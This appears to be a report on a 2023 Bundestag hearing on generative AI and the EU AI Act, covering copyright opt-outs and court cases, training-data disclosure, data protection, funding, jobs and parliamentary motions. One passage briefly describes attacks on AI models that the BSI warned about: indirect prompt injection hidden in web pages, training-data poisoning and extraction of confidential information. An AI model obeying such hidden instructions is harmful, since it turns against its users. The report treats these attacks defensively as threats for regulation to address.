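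Rößner asked whether this veto applied to AI models and whether it was practicable. Hacker assumed that it did apply, but said that it worked for neither rights holders nor developers. Many rights holders had never heard of it. Worse, there was no standard way to declare it, so a developer willing to respect it could not tell whether it was there. No one can check 20 million data points by hand for a veto in a metatag.

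Sitte returned to the subject in the last question of the hearing, asking what lawmakers should do about the missing standard and what should happen to models trained before there was one. Hacker replied that the Commission should set a standard as fast as possible, and that people without technical skills had to be able to use it. On the existing models, the most contentious copyright issue of the day, he said only that the question was very complicated. The chair then closed the session.

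The missing standard mattered in the dispute between the photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a Hamburg non-profit. LAION compiled a dataset of almost six billion links to images with descriptions, which the makers of Stable Diffusion used for training. In 2021 it downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from an agency's website to check that the description matched. The site's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloads. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the exception for research. It suggested in passing that plain English might count as machine-readable because AI can now read it.

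In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal and was stricter about the opt-out. It held that a sentence in plain English was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, so the prohibition had no effect. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. If the judgment stands, many objections written in ordinary language before suitable software existed will also have no effect.

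The AI Act did not create the standard Hacker asked for. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations of rights. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 promise to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should not access. Only the site's operator can edit this file, so it helps a newspaper that runs its own site but is of little use to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. In December 2025 the Commission was still consulting on which other methods developers should recognise.

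### Disclosing the training data

Hacker supported the aim of having developers summarise copyrighted training material, as the Parliament's draft proposed, because authors cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. He objected to the word "copyrighted". Even specialists often disagree about whether a work is protected, and a developer with 20 million images could not afford a legal opinion on each. He proposed that developers disclose everything that might be protected and let authors decide whether to make a claim.

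Helberger called disclosure an important first step but said it leaves rights holders to bring lawsuits and produce the evidence themselves, which is hardest for those with little money. Andrulis wanted copyright kept out of the AI Act. He told Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU that separate laws for copyright, data protection and AI would give companies more certainty.

The AI Act went against Andrulis and largely followed Hacker. It requires a public summary of all training content, whether or not it is protected by copyright, so developers need no legal opinions on what is protected. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, developers must list the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top ten per cent of domains by volume, with a lower threshold for small firms. They do not have to list individual works. Helberger's objection therefore remains, because a novelist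 can learn that a developer copied a certain website but usually not whether her novel was in the material.

### Models that are already trained

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court partly answered Sitte's question about existing models. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely intact in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this "memorisation" was itself a copy under copyright law. It held that the data-mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because the exception covers copies made to analyse works, not their lasting storage in a model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

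On this reasoning, an opt-out makes no difference for any work that a model has memorised, and a model trained years ago can still infringe copyright today. The reasoning does not extend to the far larger number of works that left no recognisable trace. The judgment was open to appeal when issued. Together with the Hamburg case, it leaves German law in the odd position that collecting pictures for a training dataset can be lawful even if the finished model is not.

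The AI Act gives developers of older models extra time and accepts incomplete summaries of training data if they cannot reconstruct what they used. The template lets them state and justify the gaps.

### Kelber's false biography

In an example he called narcissistic, Kelber said he had asked ChatGPT for his own biography and it had made up almost everything except his current post. He is a computer scientist who once worked at an AI research institute, but ChatGPT described him as a lawyer who had been an assistant at a university chair. He found this merely ridiculous, but asked what would happen if someone relied on such a text when choosing among applicants for a job, a flat or an insurance policy.

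He began his written case by saying that data protection law applies from the moment anyone first processes personal data to develop, train or use any AI system. He considered the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a good base, but not enough. He wanted more specific rules, partly because under data protection law, as he put it, all the liability ends up with the last link in the chain.

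The BfDI statement describes how foundation models make it harder for people to use their GDPR rights to see, correct and delete data about them. Someone who finds a false claim about themselves in a chatbot's answer will complain to the firm that runs the chatbot, which often did not build the model and cannot change it. Kelber feared that people would have to pursue every present and future operator of the same model one by one. He therefore wanted developers to build in and document a process through which operators could have the data corrected.

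He was stricter about children's data, arguing that it should not go into the models at all and that developers should have to show convincingly how they had kept it out. But he rejected compulsory identification for young users because it would end anonymous use for everyone. Hacker, by contrast, recommended age checks like those OpenAI had apparently introduced to satisfy the Italian data protection authority.

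Regulators have since disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store any, so people can assert their rights only over a system's inputs and outputs. That December the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, decided that the answer depends on the model. A developer who claims that a model contains no personal data must show that the chance of extracting any is insignificant. The Board also accepted that developers can sometimes train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". In May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court applied that basis when it refused to stop Meta from training its AI on the public posts of adult users. None of these decisions created the correction process Kelber wanted.

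He had also offered his authority's help with supervision under the AI Act, since the authority would have to examine these systems anyway. The government's bill of February 2026 gave the leading role to the Federal Network Agency instead.

### Attackers, tests and explanations

Schabhüser mainly added that attackers would use the new models too, so defenders had to make the most of AI as well. The BSI warned in writing that criminals can have a model write deceptive messages or malware, and that a firm using a model may get insecure code from it or find that its confidential inputs have been used for further training. It also described attacks on the models themselves. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page. In a poisoning attack, he tampers with the training data, and in a privacy attack, he extracts confidential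 information from the model.

When Domscheit-Berg asked whether the AI Act dealt with such threats, Schabhüser said the threat was fairly high but solvable, and doubted that the draft went into this much detail. He expected industry-specific technical standards to supply it. The final Act lists poisoning and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that high-risk systems must withstand, but still leaves the detail to standards.

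Schabhüser told the members that Germany had wasted two years on standardisation. Three years later, the European standards were still not ready, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. According to Lewis Silkin, the amending regulation of July 2026 set the new deadlines at the latest dates the Commission had proposed.

Both officials also commented in writing on the Future of Life Institute's letter. The BSI rejected the proposed pause because nobody could check that developers were observing it. It preferred to keep powerful systems out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests. Kelber doubted that a pause would achieve much without coordinated work on the letter's aims. He did not share the concern in the letter that AI systems cannot be reliably controlled, and wrote that they can be with proper regulation and oversight.

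Schabhüser was more cautious about how well anyone understood the systems. He stressed explainability, the ability to say why an AI produced a given result, especially where decisions depend on that result or the system makes them automatically. He said this still needed investment in research. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, but it cannot guarantee that anyone can explain what happened inside the model.

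## What the parliamentary groups pressed for and what they did afterwards

The members asked about the law on models and content, as well as money, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Each group had only a few minutes, so its questions could give only a rough idea of what it wanted. The speeches and votes later in 2023 are a better guide. Five of the six groups turned out to agree on whether to treat the models themselves as high-risk.

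### What each group wanted to know

Parsa Marvi, who asked all the SPD's questions, first asked what developers should disclose about their training data and how users could understand it. According to the Bundestag transcript, Wachter compared such disclosure to the label on a tin of soup. She said developers should record where the data came from, whether anyone had tested them for bias, what the tests found and who had paid for them. Because a list of ingredients helps only people who know something about nutrition, she also wanted training for those who build on the models. She added that disclosure would not excuse a harmful product, just as a warning on the tin would not entitle a manufacturer to sell poisonous soup.

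Marvi then asked how a society could negotiate the values of a democratic AI, given that China was pushing for a socialist one and Elon Musk wanted a "TruthGPT". Wachter replied that AI is not an alien whom people must beg to adopt their values. She said a team that trains face recognition only on white faces has already made a value decision, so she wanted people who think differently in the laboratory from the first day. This is good advice for developers, but it hardly explains how a society could negotiate values. Weßels came closer to an answer in her written statement. Since no worldwide standard separates acceptable from unacceptable output, she proposed that developers keep adjusting their models using test scenarios accepted by the society in question.

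For the CDU/CSU, Ronja Kemmer opened with the figure that only a tenth of generative AI came from Europe. She asked Andrulis what most needed changing in the AI Act and how bad rules would affect Europe as a place to develop AI. He wanted as little regulation as possible, because Europe had too few AI researchers and founders for them to spend half their energy on compliance.

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked Rothe much the same thing as Kemmer, though his party was in government and Kemmer's was in opposition. Rothe called Germany's and Europe's appeal to AI companies "pretty sad". He said Europe had the talent, and its manufacturers and drug companies had the data, but uncertainty about the rules was driving founders away. He added that the uses the Act classed as high-risk were often those with the greatest potential benefit. He said people at an AI event in New York the day before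 had smiled at the EU's efforts, although everyone there also thought AI needed regulation. When Funke-Kaiser asked which of the three drafts he preferred, Rothe chose none of them. He suggested an expert task force that could adapt the rules faster, as an alternative to the private inspectors he had proposed.

Tabea Rößner asked the Greens' questions herself. She took regulation for granted and asked about its design: graded duties, power over public opinion, copyright and carbon emissions. Hacker thought the European Parliament was moving in the right direction on emissions but not far enough. He wanted much more transparency and sustainability impact assessments, which the final Act does not require.

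Barbara Lenk of the AfD asked mainly about state support, but also how Germany could promote open-source AI. She left the second question open to anyone, and Muller, the Left's nominee, answered it by recommending investment in people with the skills to build alternatives to OpenAI. Weßels had praised open-source groups in writing because they publish their models, data and code, and so already provide most of the transparency she wanted from developers.

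The Left asked about outside checks, the exemption for research and the state's own AI. Joana Cotar, who belonged to no group, said that everyone had already said everything about regulation. It reminded her of how companies had cried "please, not like this" over the EU's data protection regulation and nobody had listened. She asked Rothe whether the EU listened to him or whether bureaucrats were deciding on something they did not understand. Rothe replied that the EU did listen, but that its procedures were too slow and its rules protected the large companies it wanted to restrain.

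### Three hundred million euros

Cotar asked Rothe how far the 300 million euros his association wanted for computing infrastructure would go when Germany was already so far behind. Rothe called it a good start and conceded that more might be necessary in the medium term. He said that in two or three years it would probably be too late. Weßels called the sum a drop in the ocean, though an important one.

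Lenk compared it with Britain, where the government had announced about 900 million pounds, more than three times as much, for a supercomputer that might make a "BritGPT" possible. She asked Hacker whether Germany should do something similar, whether money was the main problem and, if so, how much it would take. Hacker wanted Germany to spend much more but named no sum. Anyone who wanted to train a large model in Germany could either rent computers from a cloud such as Microsoft's, which meant the data would end up in the United States, or ask the research centre in Jülich, which had little capacity to spare. He suggested a joint initiative with France. He also thought that money would achieve little without legal certainty and skilled people, who were hard to recruit.

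Nobody at the hearing opposed spending the 300 million euros, but nobody explained what the money would buy or who could use it. Weßels argued that the government had declared AI a key technology in its 2018 strategy and should act accordingly. Her point about consistency is fair, but it does not show that the money would produce a competitive model. She also reported that the European Commission had tried several times to set up public-private partnerships in this field, so far without success. She suspected that the incentives were wrong and wanted someone to find out why the attempts had failed.

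Weßels and Rothe both thought the state could do more as a customer. Rothe said the state could help a company far more by buying its AI services than by giving it a grant. Weßels pointed to the backlog in digitising German public offices, which she saw as a large market for generative AI. She also wanted funding programmes for small firms to include legal advice.

Weßels's main proposal was a cross-ministry unit to deal with three problems she saw: AI had too low a priority, government was too slow, and too many ministries shared the responsibility, sometimes in competition with one another. Lenk asked whether another body would get lost in the existing tangle of responsibilities. Weßels admitted the danger and said she wanted to bring in existing organisations, not throw everything out. But she did not say what powers the unit would have over the ministries, and without any it could do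 little about their rivalry. In 2025 a new government addressed the same problem differently, by creating a separate ministry for digital affairs.

Jülich did get more capacity when its supercomputer JUPITER, already planned at the time of the hearing, opened in September 2025. It cost about 500 million euros, including several years of operation, and the EU paid half. Companies can apply to train AI models on it.

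In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than 500 million dollars in new funding, though much of this was research money and orders rather than investment in the company. By the autumn of 2024 Andrulis had concluded that a European language model was not enough to sustain the company, which turned to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI models, including those of other developers. The AI Act's duties on models did not yet apply, so the cost of complying with them cannot by itself explain the change. Andrulis had complained in 2023 that uncertainty about the rules was already deterring customers, but he had also described a gap in capital that lighter rules would not have closed.

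### Jobs, works councils and data labellers

Kellermann used his opening statement to warn the members about job forecasts. His example was a study in which researchers at OpenAI estimated how many American workers language models would affect. Kellermann (2023), in *Anwendungsmöglichkeiten von Foundation Models und Auswirkungen auf Arbeit und Beschäftigung*, explained the method behind this kind of study:

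1. The researchers take a database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. The American one also rates how difficult they are.
2. They estimate which of these tasks AI can do. In a study by the bank Goldman Sachs, the source of a much-quoted figure of 300 million lost jobs, AI could match people up to level 4 on a scale of 7.
3. They add up the tasks for each occupation and work out how much of the workforce is "exposed".

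In the OpenAI study, the most exposed occupations were those in which a model could at least halve the time a task takes. They included translators, writers, opinion researchers and PR staff. About 80 per cent of American workers would have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent would have at least half affected. Higher earners were more exposed.

Workers whose tasks are exposed to AI may keep their jobs, since a translator who works twice as fast may translate twice as much. Kellermann also had several objections to the data. Even routine work depends on unspoken knowledge and experience of things going wrong, which the databases do not contain. Some tasks teach people the skills they need for others, so an employer cannot always automate one and keep the rest. The forecasts also assume that every firm will adopt the technology fully, even if employees object or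 the law restricts its use. Nobody could know what generative AI would be able to do later.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they apply to reassuring forecasts as well. Kellermann told the members that in the newer studies job gains and losses mostly balanced out, whereas in 2013 researchers had thought machines could replace about half of all work. If the databases are too crude to predict mass unemployment, they can't rule it out either. His last objection could even mean the studies underestimated the effect. He put more trust in the studies' productivity estimates, up to 1.5 per cent extra growth a year over ten years, because these at least indicated how far AI could complement human work.

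He did have evidence that using AI takes skill. In a 2022 experiment, programmers who worked with an AI assistant wrote code with more security holes than those who worked without one, but believed their code had fewer. He thought a good assistant should point out ambiguities in a request instead of satisfying the user as fast as possible. Small firms with specialised work also had to describe their situation in detail, because a general model knew little about their field, and this revealed confidential information to the company running the model.

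Kemmer asked Andrulis whether AI would replace workers or relieve them. Andrulis expected it to relieve them, because Germany was short of workers of every kind. He saw a danger that other countries would use AI sooner and better, and said Germany was already among the last to adopt it.

When Marvi asked how employees could learn to work with generative AI, Kellermann recommended works councils, which employees elect to represent them in German companies. He called their members good "co-digitalizers" because they often know better than management how the work is done and what training people need. He wanted employees to take part in developing and introducing AI systems, including in small and medium-sized firms. Most small German firms have no works council, and he did not say who would fill that role there. He warned in writing that skills would lose their value especially fast in firms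 that offered no training. The final AI Act requires employers to inform employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but gives them no say in the decision.

Lenk asked whether German pupils, students and workers were qualified and motivated enough for the changes ahead. Kellermann said nobody could answer this in general, though Germany lagged somewhat in digital skills. He approved of the states that had made computing compulsory at school. He also wanted the AI Act to distinguish between uses in education. He saw little risk in a teacher preparing lessons with AI and taking responsibility for the result, but thought chatbots that advise students and software that assigns marks needed more caution.

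Marvi's last question was which duties of care companies should have towards the people who sort traumatic material for OpenAI so that its models learn to avoid it. Kellermann named none, but said that workers in Kenya and elsewhere looked at cruel content for one or two dollars an hour. He wanted to treat training data like any other supply chain, and thought that decent conditions could give European models a competitive advantage. Wachter had already complained in her opening statement that the draft Act contained very little about these workers. The final Act has no rules on their conditions.

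### AI in the government's own offices

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left had asked the government in writing where it used AI. The answer, published the day before the hearing, listed more than 100 systems in 13 ministries and the authorities under them. The government refused to give her any information about the police, the security agencies and the foreign intelligence service, even in classified form, because it saw a danger to the welfare of the state. It also admitted that it had no binding scheme for classifying the risks of its AI. A planned office to assess the security authorities' algorithms did not exist yet.

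Domscheit-Berg worried about racial discrimination in particular, and said that parliament could not supervise what it could not see. Muller told her that the AI Act would treat law enforcement as a high-risk area and require transparency and registration in an EU database. But the member states wanted to exempt national security. Muller opposed this because almost anything could count as national security and AI could do the most harm in these areas.

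The final Act includes the exemption the member states wanted for systems used exclusively for national security, and the police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the database. Domscheit-Berg would not have got her answer under the Act, though a national parliament can still demand more from its own government.

Checking what the state does with AI can be difficult even without secrecy. A government commission on the welfare state proposed using AI in discretionary decisions by public authorities. A parliamentary paper in the Bundestag elected in 2025 described this use as highly problematic, on the grounds that it may be impossible to trace how a system reached its result.

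### The Left's motion and the vote against it

Four weeks after the hearing, the Left turned its questions into a motion. In *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) asked the Bundestag to instruct the government on how to negotiate in Brussels. Several of their demands came straight from the hearing. They wanted an authority to check high-risk systems before release and the exemption for research to end once the public can use a system. They also wanted the government to arrange a uniform, machine-readable opt-out for copyright holders, assess the risks of its own AI systems and list them in a public register.

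The Left went further than the experts on two points. Sitte and colleagues wanted to treat all foundation models and general-purpose systems like high-risk ones. Muller, their own nominee, had proposed this only for models whose developers could reasonably expect a high-risk use. The Left also wanted responsibility for complying with the Act assigned unalterably to either the provider or the user of a system, while Hacker, Helberger and Wachter had all argued for sharing it along the value chain.

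The Bundestag debated the motion on 6 July 2023 as the last item of the day, shortly before 11 p.m. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 115. Sitzung* (2023), Sitte asked the members whether they would take a medicine that nobody had tested or approved. Armand Zorn of the SPD liked her demands on labelling and transparency but rejected the high-risk rule, arguing that the law should regulate the use of a technology and not the technology itself. His position was close to what Hacker and Rothe had argued in May and differed from that of Wachter, whom the SPD had nominated. Zorn preferred regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI under the authorities' supervision before they release it.

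Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU opened by quoting an article by Rothe about Europeans who watch new developments instead of shaping them. He wanted the AI Act to contain only general principles and the laws for each sector, such as transport, to contain the concrete rules. He also complained that nobody could tell who spoke for Germany in Brussels, since the transport and economy ministers were both involved and the consumer protection ministry objected. Weßels had described the same kind of fragmentation.

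Jarzombek wanted global standards as a safeguard against superintelligence. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens, by contrast, thought that parts of industry were raising such science-fiction scenarios to distract from what AI was already doing. Lenk called AI a neutral tool and compared it to a drone with a camera, which can film a climber or follow citizens through a city. Funke-Kaiser described the motion as the epitome of hostility to technology.

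In the sharpest exchange, Jarzombek said that the government had just cut AI funding in its draft research budget by almost a quarter. Funke-Kaiser did not dispute the figure, but replied that the research minister was driving AI research forward and that Germany had about 170 AI start-ups. Both he and Lenk called for data centres suited to AI. Six weeks after the hearing, members of the government and the opposition still agreed that Germany needed more computing power.

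The Digital Committee voted on the motion on 8 November. According to the Bundestag minutes, every other group recommended rejecting it, though for different reasons. Rößner supported a public register of the state's AI and wanted rules for foundation models to be graded, as in the Digital Services Act, but she thought the blanket high-risk class went too far. Marvi wanted the AI Act itself to require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works, as the European Parliament had proposed. Kemmer objected to the proposed ban on software that recognises emotions, because a project in southern Germany used such software to help autistic children. Funke-Kaiser thanked the government for coming to share his view that the EU should not overregulate foundation models.

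The European Parliament's Article 28b had not declared foundation models high-risk, so the vote did not reject it. The Greens wanted some of its duties, as did the SPD on copyright. But the motion contained no middle option, and the committee did not draft one. That left the choice to the government, which joined France and Italy later that month in opposing binding duties on models.

### The other motions and the question of supervision

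The CDU/CSU and the AfD had each introduced their own motion on 4 July. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) called for Germany to take a committed and "innovation-friendly" part in the negotiations. The AfD's motion, *Umsetzung deutscher Positionen im Rahmen der Trilog-Verhandlungen zur Verabschiedung eines europäischen Gesetzes* (Lenk, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023), called for a formal opinion addressed to the government, the same instrument that the Left had chosen. The Bundestag had planned to debate both motions on 7 July but took them off the agenda. Members discussed them for almost 70 minutes on 13 October, less than two months before the deal in Brussels, and then sent them to the committees (Bundestag, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023).

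In the meantime, the AfD had asked the government in writing whether the United States and China would soon dominate the market if Germany did not invest decisively in generative AI, and whether Article 28b was flexible and precise enough for such a fast-moving field (list of 11 September; Bundestag, 2023).

The Left had also demanded that Germany name a supervisory authority and give it enough money. Marvi thought this was premature while nobody knew what the Act would require. Kemmer asked the government who would do the work. Anna Christmann of the economy ministry replied that the authorities already responsible for each sector should supervise AI there, to avoid bottlenecks. Jarzombek had warned in July against repeating the experience with data protection, where Bavaria allowed things that Lower Saxony did not.

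On 15 May 2024 the committee held another hearing, on how much room the finished Act left to national lawmakers. The governing coalition then collapsed, voters elected a new Bundestag, and Germany missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. The new government's bill of February 2026 combined the two approaches, with the Federal Network Agency as coordinator and existing authorities in charge of the sectors they already supervised.
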